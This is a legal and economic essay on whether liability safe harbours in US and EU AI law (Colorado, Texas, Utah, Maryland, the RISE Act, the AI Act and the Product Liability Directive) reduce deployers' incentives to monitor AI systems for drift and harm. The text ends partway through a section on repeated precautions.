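# Do legal safe harbours for AI deployers weaken their incentive to keep watching for harm?

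## What a safe harbour is and what watching an AI system involves

A safe harbour is a legal rule that removes or reduces liability for anyone who meets stated conditions. American law has many, including ones for companies that publish financial forecasts and websites that remove pirated material when notified. Legislators now write or propose similar rules for organisations that use artificial intelligence on other people. For instance, a hospital might avoid liability for a missed diagnosis if it had tested its diagnostic software in an approved way before using it. But software that worked when it was installed can go wrong later, so someone has to keep checking it. The question is whether an organisation that the law already protects still has enough reason to do so.

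### Deployers and developers

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work in ways that affect other people, such as a hospital predicting which patients will deteriorate, an employer sorting applications, a bank scoring loans or a landlord screening tenants. The developer is the organisation that builds or supplies the system. European law defines deployers a little more broadly. Recital 13, on the European Commission's AI Act site, includes any person or body using an AI system under its authority, except for personal and non-professional use. An organisation can be both deployer and developer. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of the US hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 used models they had built themselves, though 80% also used models from their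 electronic health record supplier.

Developers and deployers see different things. A developer knows the training data, the insides of the model and what the next update will change, and may hear from hundreds of customers. A deployer knows who the patients or applicants are, what staff do with the output, and what happened afterwards. Recital 93 of the EU's AI Act, in Mishcon de Reya's online edition, gives this as a reason for putting duties on deployers. It calls them "best placed to understand" how the system will be used in practice, and so able to spot risks that nobody foresaw in development. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, quotes a comment in which the software company Salesforce argues that the customer, and not Salesforce, knows the risk of harm to the affected individual. Salesforce has an obvious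 interest in saying so, but *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites independent researchers who make much the same point, that developers do not know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from its own customers, and passes the information on.

So a developer cannot easily take over the monitoring if a deployer stops. The deployer's information is also incomplete. It can rarely inspect the model's inner workings, it may not know which AI tools its staff use on personal accounts, and a small hospital may treat too few patients to tell a rare failure from bad luck.

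### Why installation is not the end of testing

Software does not wear out as a pump does. The trouble comes because a model's surroundings change, or because the model itself does.

A model may be used on a different population from the one it learned from. The standard example is a sepsis predictor from Epic, a large supplier of health records software. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, an article on evaluating healthcare AI, reports that outside researchers measured an AUROC of 0.63, far below the advertised figure. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the condition above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.) The article treats the case as a mismatch between the patients in the original evaluation and the patients in the wards. The advertised figure did not hold for the new patients, although the model itself had not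 deteriorated. Performance can also change over time at a single site, which engineers call drift. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUROC stayed around 0.70 over nineteen weeks of use but ranged between 0.66 and 0.74. That is a mild case, but a hospital would only know this by measuring performance.

Vendors also change their products after release. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) lists the ways a clinical system can change: a new underlying model, new instructions, new tools, or a change in the record templates that the system reads. *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (DHInsights, 2026) reported that a committee reviews new AI products, but not AI features that switch on inside existing business software.

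The way staff use a system also changes. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, warns that users of tools built on large language models come to over-rely on them, often because the output sounds just as authoritative when the underlying calculation is uncertain. Tests of the model's accuracy may miss this, because accuracy can stay the same while the nurse or recruiter who used to catch its mistakes stops doing so.

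### What monitoring consists of

Ongoing monitoring means checking a system for errors and harm after it is in use, and acting on what turns up. It starts with logs that record the system's inputs and outputs, which version was running and what the member of staff then decided. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*).

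Someone then has to compare a sample of outputs with the correct answers, which often arrive late. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) points out that confirmed diagnoses may arrive long after the prediction or not at all. The problem is worse in hiring, since an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Some hospitals use a second AI system to judge the first one's output, which saves labour, but the second system can also drift. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends having the judge re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled, to see whether it has changed, and having clinicians review fresh cases, to see whether it still works well on current patients.

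The deployer also has to compare results across groups, because a system's overall accuracy can hold steady while the system fails one ethnic group. This requires knowing who belongs to which group, and many deployers do not have that information. Some health insurers estimate race from first names, surnames and addresses. In a survey of insurers, 32 companies used statistical methods to infer characteristics such as race and 52 did not, according to a summary by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner for other state regulators (Humphreys, 2025, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*).

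Complaints are the cheapest source of information, but they are skewed. Participants in workshops that Rao and colleagues ran for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation said people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. People who do not know that an AI system assessed them will not complain about it.

Finally, watching an AI system involves having the power to change it or switch it off. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework now in use at Stanford Health Care. It covers whether the software is running properly, whether its output is still accurate and whether it still benefits patients and clinicians. Each system has a monitoring plan that specifies the metric, the review date, the person responsible and what that person should do if the metric changes. If a hospital collects the metric but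 gives nobody authority to act on it, it can only observe problems.

### How many deployers do this

The best figures come from hospitals. A *Health Affairs* study, summarised by the University of Minnesota, drew on a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias.

Chang and colleagues, at the federal health technology office, report that in 2024, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI tested at least some of their models for accuracy, 74% tested for bias, and 79% did some evaluation or monitoring after launch. The shares that did so for all or most of their models were 71%, 57% and 58%. The first two of these stricter figures had risen from 63% and 44% a year earlier, so hospitals were getting more thorough. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* gives 58.1% as the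 share of hospitals that monitored after launch, but this is almost certainly the share that did so for all or most of their models.

Even the lower numbers may be too high. Hospitals reported on themselves, and about half of those approached responded. The question about the period after launch combined "evaluation or monitoring", so a single check one month after installation would count. 18% of hospitals did not know whether they did any post-launch evaluation or monitoring, and 21% did not know whether anyone had tested for bias.

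Newer evidence is thinner but supports the same conclusion. In UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), a survey of only two dozen or so health-system leaders, 92% said they evaluated outside AI tools before deployment and 44% had a dedicated environment for testing them. DHInsights found that health systems could readily describe their launch checks but were much less clear about who was checking eighteen months later. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) concluded that most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring. Developers do not seem to be compensating for this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a plan for post-deployment surveillance in only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

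Among the health insurers in Humphreys's survey, 63 tested for drift (25 did not), 63 tested outcomes for bias (21 did not), and 59 audited their models (25 did not). State regulators used their examination powers to run the survey, so companies had to answer, but they also had good reason to appear diligent. On employers' use of AI, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement of its hiring-AI law "ineffective", with faulty handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

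Hospitals in 2024 had no general shield against suits over predictive software, so a safe harbour cannot explain most of these gaps. A lack of money explains much of the problem. IHI, a healthcare improvement institute, judges that most health systems lack the staff and funds to monitor comprehensively, and participants in the federal workshops complained of cost, a shortage of experts and a lack of incentives to worry about harm to outsiders. Monitoring is therefore already patchy without a safe harbour, and any effect of legal protection would be in addition to that.

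### The law without a safe harbour

A deployer is usually liable in negligence, which covers only harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Developers may also face product liability, at least where courts accept that software is a product. Product liability includes strict liability, which applies however careful the defendant was, although American courts often decide design and warning cases using a test close to negligence. Employers, banks and landlords must also comply with discrimination and credit statutes. Liability under any of these laws depends on someone bringing a claim, and NTIA notes that people often cannot prove, or even recognise, that an AI system led to their harm.

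In most American courts, a deployer that followed every applicable regulation can still be found negligent, though a jury may give weight to its compliance as evidence of care. *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2007) gives the example of a regulation that requires a precaution level of 40. An injurer at 39 is automatically negligent, because most American courts treat an unexcused breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself. An injurer at 40 may still lose, because the court may decide that reasonable care called for 50. Most European systems reach a similar result, though in Germany and Portugal a breach only creates a presumption of fault.

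De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci were writing about accidents in general, and courts have decided few cases about AI deployers. The rule should apply to them too, because it concerns how regulation relates to reasonable care, not any one technology. If so, a hospital that validated a sepsis model exactly as a regulation required, then ignored a year of complaints from its nurses, could still lose a negligence case. The default rule therefore gives deployers a reason to keep watching for harm after they have met the regulation's requirements. A safe harbour changes that rule, and how much it does so depends on its form.

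### Forms of protection, from strongest to weakest

| Form | What it does | What an injured person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Federal law displaces state law, including state-law suits for damages | Nothing under the displaced law, even if the federal standard was poor |
| Immunity | A statute bars claims against a class of defendants | Sue under an exception, often for gross negligence or deliberate harm |
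| Compliance defence | Following a regulation or recognised standard defeats the claim, or counts strongly against it | Show that the defendant did not comply; under weaker versions, argue that care required more |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court starts from an assumption in the defendant's favour | Disprove it with evidence |
| Affirmative defence | The defendant escapes if it raises and proves certain facts | Win if the defendant's proof fails |
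| Cure period | A violator has a set time after notice to fix the problem and avoid a penalty | Seek compensation, if the law otherwise allows a suit |
| Reduced damages | The claim succeeds but the award is smaller | Recover part of the loss, or lose only punitive damages |

The ranking is rough, and the labels overlap. For example, a legislature can frame a compliance defence as an affirmative defence, because that term describes who must prove what. The defence may then end the case outright, but the deployer has to produce the evidence.

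Ausness (1996), in *The Case for a "Strong" Regulatory Compliance Defense*, explains why the top of the table matters. He thought federal agencies generally regulated product safety well and wanted courts to defer to them, but he rejected preemption as a general solution because it blocks suits even where the federal standard is obsolete or inadequate. He preferred a compliance defence that would protect manufacturers as long as the standard was reasonably adequate. He also discusses an earlier proposal by the law professor James Henderson, under which a product that met federal regulations would be presumed safe unless the claimant showed by clear and convincing evidence that the regulation fell short. Very few states then treated compliance as a complete defence. Ausness was writing about manufacturers, whose designs an agency can examine before sale. A deployer's conduct continues for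 years after approval, and an agency can judge little of it in advance.

The conditions of a safe harbour matter as much for monitoring as its form does. A deployer can meet some conditions once, by commissioning a test before launch, and others only by continuing to check. Residual liability, the liability that remains after a deployer has met the conditions, may be nil or may still cover harm that the deployer knew about and did nothing to address. Another danger is paper compliance, which means having the documents or programme a rule asks for without the conduct they are meant to show. The Future Society, a policy organisation, warned NTIA of one version of this, "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to evade liability.

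There are three positions in this debate. The first is that a safe harbour makes deployers watch less, because a deployer that no longer pays for harm has less reason to spend money finding it. The second is that fear of lawsuits discourages deployers from looking for harm, because every error they record may become evidence against them, and that protection would make it safe to look. The third is that neither lawsuits nor deployers' own motives are reliable enough, so regulators or certifiers should do the watching.

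## Protections for AI deployers in current and proposed law

### Colorado's safe harbour and its repeal

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a deployer had to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by any AI system that was a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and similar matters. If the attorney general sued a deployer that had met the act's detailed requirements, the court would rebuttably presume that the deployer had used reasonable care.

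Most of those requirements recurred, so a single test before launch would not have earned a deployer the presumption. The deployer had to keep its risk management programme up to date, complete an impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification, and check the system for discrimination every year. Each assessment had to describe how the deployer monitored the system after launch. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Deployers with fewer than fifty employees were exempt from most of these requirements if they used the system as its developer intended and did not train it on their own data.

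The act also gave deployers an affirmative defence if they could show that they had found their own violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, had fixed it, and had otherwise followed a recognised framework for managing AI risk.

Both protections in the 2024 act applied only to actions brought by the attorney general. A tenant rejected by a screening model could still sue the landlord under discrimination law, and the landlord could not rely on the presumption in that case. At most, the act protected deployers from a regulator's penalties without reducing their exposure to damages.

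The legislature replaced the act before the state had enforced it, so nobody found out how deployers would respond. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), describes heavy industry pushback and a federal suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, during which the attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcement. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though xAI signalled in May that it would ask the court to block it too.

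The new act mostly requires deployers to inform people. They must give notice that an automated system will influence a decision, explain an unfavourable outcome within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The act drops the earlier duty of reasonable care, the annual assessment and the annual check for discrimination. Developers must give deployers instructions for monitoring, but the act does not oblige deployers to follow them. Human review will catch some errors, but only when someone asks for it. Hospitals and other organisations covered by federal health privacy law are exempt from nearly all of these requirements, except when they make employment decisions.

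The safe harbour that remains is a cure period. If the attorney general thinks a deployer can fix a violation, the office must send a notice of violation and wait 60 days before suing. The cure period expires in 2030, and the attorney general need not offer it to a deployer that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A deployer that audits its own notices, finds gaps and doesn't fix them therefore risks losing the cure period for a knowing violation, while one that never audits avoids that risk. This probably does little to discourage audits, since a missing notice is cheap to fix.

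The enforcement threat behind the cure period is also modest. Colorado's legislature budgeted $46,190 for the attorney general's office in the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post. Maryland's attorney general, by comparison, estimated that litigating under a 2026 AI liability bill would require a lawyer and a technologist, costing $276,569 in the first year, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). Every year from January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report how many cure periods the office offered and how many deployers missed them. Those figures will be useful because there is currently almost no data on how deployers use an AI safe harbour.

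### Why it matters that the duty went too

Colorado's legislature removed the safe harbour and the duty at the same time, so the change is not a clean test of the effect of removing a safe harbour alone.

Under the 2024 act, a landlord using a screening model had to check every year whether it was rejecting too many applicants from one ethnic group, and the check helped the landlord earn the presumption. If the legislature had repealed only the presumption, the yearly check would still have been compulsory, and the landlord would have had to defend its care on the facts if the attorney general sued. Its incentive to check would have been about as strong as before, and perhaps stronger. The legislature instead repealed both the presumption and the requirement to check.

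If Colorado deployers monitor less in 2027 than they would have under the 2024 act, the obvious explanation will be the removal of that act's duty. The drop would therefore not show that safe harbours encourage monitoring. It also would not show that protection makes deployers careless, because these deployers have less protection than the act promised them.

Deployers remain subject to ordinary liability. Under the new act, compliance is no defence to a claim under any other law, and courts in discrimination cases divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's responsibility. The act also voids most contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. A landlord therefore usually can't rely on an indemnity from its software supplier, although it may still take out insurance.

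### Texas: a reward for discovery

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, protects developers and deployers from civil penalties. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, which run up to $200,000 for a violation that the defendant cannot cure. The act creates a rebuttable presumption that the defendant used reasonable care, and the defendant does not have to do anything to qualify for it. The act also gives violators a 60-day cure period, in which they must fix the problem, document the fix and change their internal policies where necessary.

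A court may not hold a defendant liable for a violation that the defendant discovered through testing, through feedback from someone who believed a violation had occurred, or by following a state agency's guidelines. An internal review also counts, but only if the defendant substantially complies with the generative AI profile published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, or with another recognised framework. Complying with NIST's profile is therefore not a defence in itself, and a deployer that finds a violation through testing doesn't need to comply with it to be protected.

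On its face, the Texas defence rewards looking for problems, but it requires only that the deployer discover a violation, whereas Colorado's 2024 defence was for one that "discovers and cures" it. Under a literal reading, a Texas deployer whose tests exposed a violation in March could leave the system running all year and still escape the penalty. A court might well reject that reading, since the cure period makes little sense if violators need not fix anything.

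The defence also covers less than it seems to, because the Texas prohibitions mostly require intent. A deployer violates the discrimination provision only if it intended to discriminate, and unequal results are not enough to prove intent. An employer whose hiring model has drifted into rejecting qualified women has probably not violated the Texas act. It may have violated federal employment law, but the Texas defence does not apply there. The Texas act therefore gives deployers little reason to look for drift or unequal error rates. It doesn't require monitoring, although the attorney general can demand a description of a deployer's monitoring after a consumer complains.

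### Utah: a policy that must be followed

Utah's law covers only mental-health chatbots but requires much more of their suppliers. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), in force since 7 May 2025, gives an affirmative defence to suppliers, meaning businesses that offer these chatbots to consumers. To use this defence, a supplier must have a written policy, file it with the state's consumer protection division, and prove that it was complying with the whole policy at the time of the alleged violation. Counsel Stack's *Mental health chatbots*, an online copy of the codified section, has the same conditions.

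The policy must describe testing before release "and regularly thereafter" to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. It must also explain how users can report harmful conversations, how the supplier will respond to acute danger in real time, and how safety and accuracy will be reviewed regularly and objectively. A supplier that tested thoroughly at launch and then stopped would lose the defence.

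The statute has two weaknesses. It does not define "regularly", so the supplier decides how often to test, and because the supplier must comply with everything in its own policy, it has a reason to promise as little as the law allows. The statute also allows the supplier to file revisions to its policy but doesn't require it to.

The defence is also narrow. It applies only to actions under the state's rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct in licensed occupations, which in practice means accusations that the chatbot practised therapy without a licence. Suppliers that have the defence keep most of their reasons to watch for harm, because users harmed by the chatbot can still sue for negligence and the state can still fine suppliers up to $2,500 for each breach of the privacy, advertising and disclosure rules.

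### Maryland and Vermont: presumptions in private suits

Bills in Maryland and Vermont went further by offering deployers a presumption in suits for damages. The Maryland General Assembly's HB 712, *Civil Actions* (2026), would let people sue developers and deployers over dangerous or defective AI products. The court would presume that the product was not defective if the deployer had "implemented and adhered to" a risk management policy that was consistent with industry best practice and set out how the deployer would identify, document and mitigate foreseeable risks.

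The bill contained no timetable for testing and did not mention monitoring by name. But it required a deployer to have "adhered to" its policy, so a hospital that skipped three of the quarterly accuracy checks its policy called for would struggle to claim the presumption. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.792* (2026) offered a similar presumption to a deployer that had "designed and implemented" a policy. A court might decide that a deployer that ignores its policy has not implemented it. Still, this wording leaves more room for paper compliance, since a deployer could argue that it met the condition by writing the policy and assigning the staff.

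Maryland's trial lawyers opposed the presumption altogether. The Maryland Association for Justice's *2026 Written Testimony* (2026) argued that it would reward internal procedures "regardless of whether the product still harms users" and make claims difficult for injured people with little money. The association's members have a financial interest in opposing the presumption because they earn their living from such suits. The association is right that the presumption depended on procedure, but claimants could still rebut it, and records showing that the deployer knew of repeated errors would be good evidence for a rebuttal.

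The presumption would have mattered less to deployers than the trial lawyers feared. Under both bills, a deployer took on the developer's liability only if it substantially changed the product or intentionally misused it. Both bills also preserved existing claims. A hospital that used a sepsis model as intended but ignored signs that it was failing would have faced an ordinary negligence claim, in which a presumption about product defects would be of limited help.

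Neither bill got far. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) records nothing for HB 712 after a hearing on 25 February, and Maryland does not carry bills over to the next year's session. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* shows no action on H.792 after its referral to committee on 28 January. Vermont's two-year session is over, and BillTrack50's *VT H0341* (2025) lists another AI bill from that session as dead on 29 May 2026, so H.792 has almost certainly died too.

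### California: one excuse removed

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, points the other way. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm, and it bars them from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was at fault. (HB 712 contained a similar bar.)

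Under AB 316, a lender can't defend against a negligence claim by arguing that the model made the decision by itself. The case therefore depends on what the lender knew or should have known about the model, and monitoring records are the natural evidence of that. AB 316 doesn't require monitoring or create a new legal claim, so its effect on deployers is indirect. Another Californian proposal, SB 813, would tie legal protection to private certification.

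### The RISE Act: protection for developers only

The best-known U.S. federal proposal for AI immunity, the RISE Act (*S. 2081*), would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the bill in the Senate in June 2025. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors in an AI product when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. The developer would have to publish a technical description of the model and its specification, and give professionals clear documentation of known limitations and failure modes. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

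The bill requires the developer to keep this information current by updating its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. If it misses the deadline and the omission causes harm, it loses the immunity for that harm. The release of a new version is easy to verify. The second trigger is weaker because the 30 days start when the developer "discovers" the failure, and a developer that does not look for failures will discover fewer of them.

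The bill protects neither the doctor nor the hospital. It displaces state-law claims against developers only, so an injured patient would have to recover from the professional or the employer. That should give a hospital more reason to monitor, since the developer would not share the damages. But the hospital would depend on documentation from a company that no longer faced a claim for the error. The bill also offers no protection to employers or landlords whose screening tools involve no learned professional. Congress has not passed the bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes before then.

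### Federal preemption

Arguments about preempting "state AI laws" conflate two kinds of law. Congress could displace state statutes written specifically for AI, such as those in Colorado, Texas and Utah, which would remove notice duties and a few monitoring conditions. Displacing the ordinary state law of negligence and product liability, under which injured people sue for damages, would remove the main legal reason most American deployers now have to keep watching for harm after they have met a regulation's requirements.

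A statute that preempted only AI-specific laws would also remove the safe harbours in those laws. A Texas deployer would lose its statutory defence along with the prohibitions the defence applies to, much as Colorado's deployers lost theirs. It would then have the same position under general law as any other business.

Whether a federal statute blocks damages suits can depend on a few words. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court considered a boating statute that barred states from enforcing a differing safety "law or regulation" but had a separate clause preserving common-law liability. The Court held that a victim's family could still sue over a missing propeller guard. In cases about medical devices, by contrast, it has read a ban on differing state "requirements" as covering many damages suits. An AI bill that barred differing "requirements" and had no clause preserving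 such suits could protect deployers far more than its sponsors say.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, targeted AI-specific state laws. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and it put some states' federal broadband money at risk. It singled out Colorado's 2024 act for criticism. The order itself changed no deployer's liability, because a president cannot repeal a state statute by order, but it called for legislation that would.

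In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the preempted laws as those related to AI *development*. If that is the final scope, states could still regulate how an employer uses a hiring model. The developer duties in Colorado's new act, including the duty to give deployers monitoring instructions, would be more exposed to preemption. Deployers might then keep their own obligations but lose some of the information they need to meet them.

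A Senate draft followed in September. By then, members of the two chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Congress had not enacted a general preemption of state AI law by early December. After the Democrats' gains in the November elections, Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Any bill still pending in January will have to start again in the new Congress. For now, no federal AI statute gives deployers general protection from damages suits.

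### The European Union: a duty without a shield

The EU has instead made monitoring compulsory. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them according to the developer's instructions. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms.

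This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until those dates, European deployers of these systems have no monitoring duty under Article 26, though data protection and sector rules still apply.

A deployer that complies with Article 26 of the EU AI Act can still be liable for damages, so the article offers no safe harbour from lawsuits. The closest it comes is a provision for banks and other financial institutions, which are treated as meeting the monitoring duty if they comply with the internal governance rules in financial services law. This prevents duplication, but a bank's AI monitoring may then be only as good as rules written for broader purposes.

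The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects that cause death, injury, property damage or loss of data. A manufacturer generally cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose after sale if the cause was a software update, or a missing safety update, within its control. This gives developers a strong reason to keep watching for harm. The directive seldom applies to deployers unless they substantially modify the system, in which case it treats them as manufacturers. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a rejected job applicant could not use it to claim compensation for the rejection.

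The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have connected monitoring to damages in fault-based claims. If a claimant showed that a deployer had failed to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions, the court could have presumed that the failure led to the system's output. This applied only if the failure was reasonably likely to have influenced the output and the output had caused the harm. The presumption was rebuttable and favoured the claimant, roughly the reverse of what Maryland and Vermont considered.

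Without it, claimants depend on national law, and member states differ on how far a breach of a statutory duty helps to prove fault. A European deployer that neglects monitoring after December 2027 could be fined by a regulator anywhere in the EU, but its risk of having to pay damages will vary by country.

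## The case that protection from suits reduces watching

Monitoring costs a deployer money every year, and most of the benefit goes to other people, such as the patient whose sepsis a nurse catches in time or the applicant whom a faulty hiring tool would have rejected. Liability gives the deployer a share of that benefit, because preventing harm saves it from paying damages. A safe harbour from damages suits removes that share, but the deployer still has to pay for monitoring. Economists worked out most of this argument decades ago for ordinary accidents such as restaurant fires, and it applies to AI deployers with some adjustments.

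### What liability adds to regulation

Much of the theory comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) lists four factors in the choice between suits and regulation: whether firms or regulators know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm they do, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. An earlier paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), models the first three mathematically.

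Each firm in the model can spend an amount x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). Firms differ in the harm, h, that an accident would cause, and each firm knows its own h. The socially optimal level of care minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm, so a firm whose accident would do more harm should spend more.

Under liability alone, a firm pays for the harm, h, only if the victim sues, which happens with probability q, and it cannot pay more than its assets, y. It therefore minimises x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y). It spends too little unless every victim sues and it can pay in full. But a more dangerous firm still spends more than a safer one, at least until the harm exceeds its assets.

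Under regulation alone, firms must meet the standard even if they are too poor to pay damages or would never be sued. But the regulator knows only how h varies across the industry, not each firm's h, so it has to set one standard for everybody. The best single standard suits the average firm, so safer firms spend too much and more dangerous firms spend too little.

When regulation and liability are both in force, each firm spends the required amount or the amount that liability makes worthwhile, whichever is greater. The regulator can set a lower standard, because the threat of suits pushes the more dangerous firms above it. Shavell finds that this combination does best unless liability is perfect, in which case regulation adds nothing, or so weak that it adds nothing to regulation.

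The combination no longer works under a full compliance defence. Once a firm has met the standard, its probability of paying for harm is zero, so the second part of its costs disappears and only x remains. The firm then minimises its costs by setting x at the standard. Each further dollar of care costs the firm a dollar and saves it nothing, no matter how dangerous it knows it is.

In Shavell's numerical example, the harm a firm would cause in an accident ranges evenly from $10,000 to $100,000, victims sue 90% of the time and each firm has $80,000. The best standard to combine with liability is $70 of care, which binds only the few firms that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. The others choose to spend more. Shavell does not add a compliance defence to the example, but if one were added, every firm would spend only $70. The most dangerous firm would cut its spending from about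 $89, and its probability of an accident would rise more than sixfold. The average cost per firm, counting both care and harm, would rise from about $95 to about $120.

However, in the same example, a regulator that knew suits were about to disappear could raise the standard to $86.12, the best level for regulation alone, and the average cost would then be about $96. Nearly all the damage comes from granting immunity for meeting a standard meant only as a minimum. The argument's force in practice therefore depends on whether regulators can write a standard good enough to work without suits.

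### Why a standard leaves so much out

Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that regulators usually should not try to list every worthwhile precaution. Suppose a sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts a restaurant's risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%, and checking for sprinklers costs $500. A regulator that inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each. A court checks only after a fire, so its expected cost is 1% of $500, or $5 per restaurant. Random inspection narrows the gap, but the lowest inspection rate that still makes restaurants comply costs $10 per restaurant.

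Courts can therefore examine many details that would be too expensive to inspect everywhere. A fire code will require certain equipment, but it may not cover how close paper decorations at a party can hang to halogen lamps. If the decorations catch fire, a court can still consider how close they were. Shavell argues that regulators leave out a precaution more often because suits can deal with it more cheaply than because they considered it and decided against it. He therefore disputes a common defence of immunity, which assumes that regulators must have rejected any precaution they left out, and concludes that meeting a regulation should not protect a party from a negligence claim.

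Monitoring an AI system involves many details that are hard to write into a rule. A rule can require a hospital to test its sepsis model every quarter, but it can't easily specify which nurses' complaints should prompt an extra test, or how soon to check the model again after somebody changes a template in the patient records.

Standards also go out of date. Schwartz (1988), in *The Role of Federal Safety Regulations in Products Liability Actions*, opposed proposals to treat compliance with federal safety standards as conclusive or presumptive proof that a product was safe enough. Courts usually treat such standards as only a minimum, and she thought the case for that rule had in some respects grown stronger. Her reasons included outdated standards, industry's control of the information that regulators need, and Reagan-era budget cuts. She was writing about manufacturers, but outdated standards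 are probably a worse problem for AI, since a supplier can replace the underlying model several times before an agency revises a rule.

### The value of finding out

Most monitoring improves safety only by informing later decisions. A drift test, for example, helps a hospital decide whether to retrain a model, restrict it or switch it off, so the test is worth paying for only if the hospital would act on the result.

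In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) examines when liability leads a party to learn about the risks it creates. Under strict liability, a party gathers the right amount of information if it pays for all the harm it causes. It bears the losses that ignorance would cause, so it weighs the cost of a test against the same benefits that society would.

The effect of negligence law is less clear-cut because it depends on what knowledge the court considers. If the court considers only whether a hospital acted sensibly on what it knew, a hospital that knew nothing is safe. But courts usually also consider what a reasonable hospital would have found out, so ignorance is no excuse and deployers have a reason to test.

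Immunity makes the answers to both questions irrelevant. The hospital pays no damages whether or not the model has drifted, so testing for drift cannot reduce what it pays. This makes monitoring more vulnerable than some other precautions. An immune hospital may still repair a fault it happens to notice, because the repair is cheap or the doctors insist, but it has little financial reason to look for faults nobody has noticed.

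### Precautions that somebody has to repeat

The law professor Mark Grady separates durable precautions, which a party buys once (a smoke alarm), from non-durable ones, which somebody has to repeat (testing the alarm's battery). When people fail to take a precaution, it is mostly the second kind, because they forget, get busy or decide that skipping it once will probably be fine.

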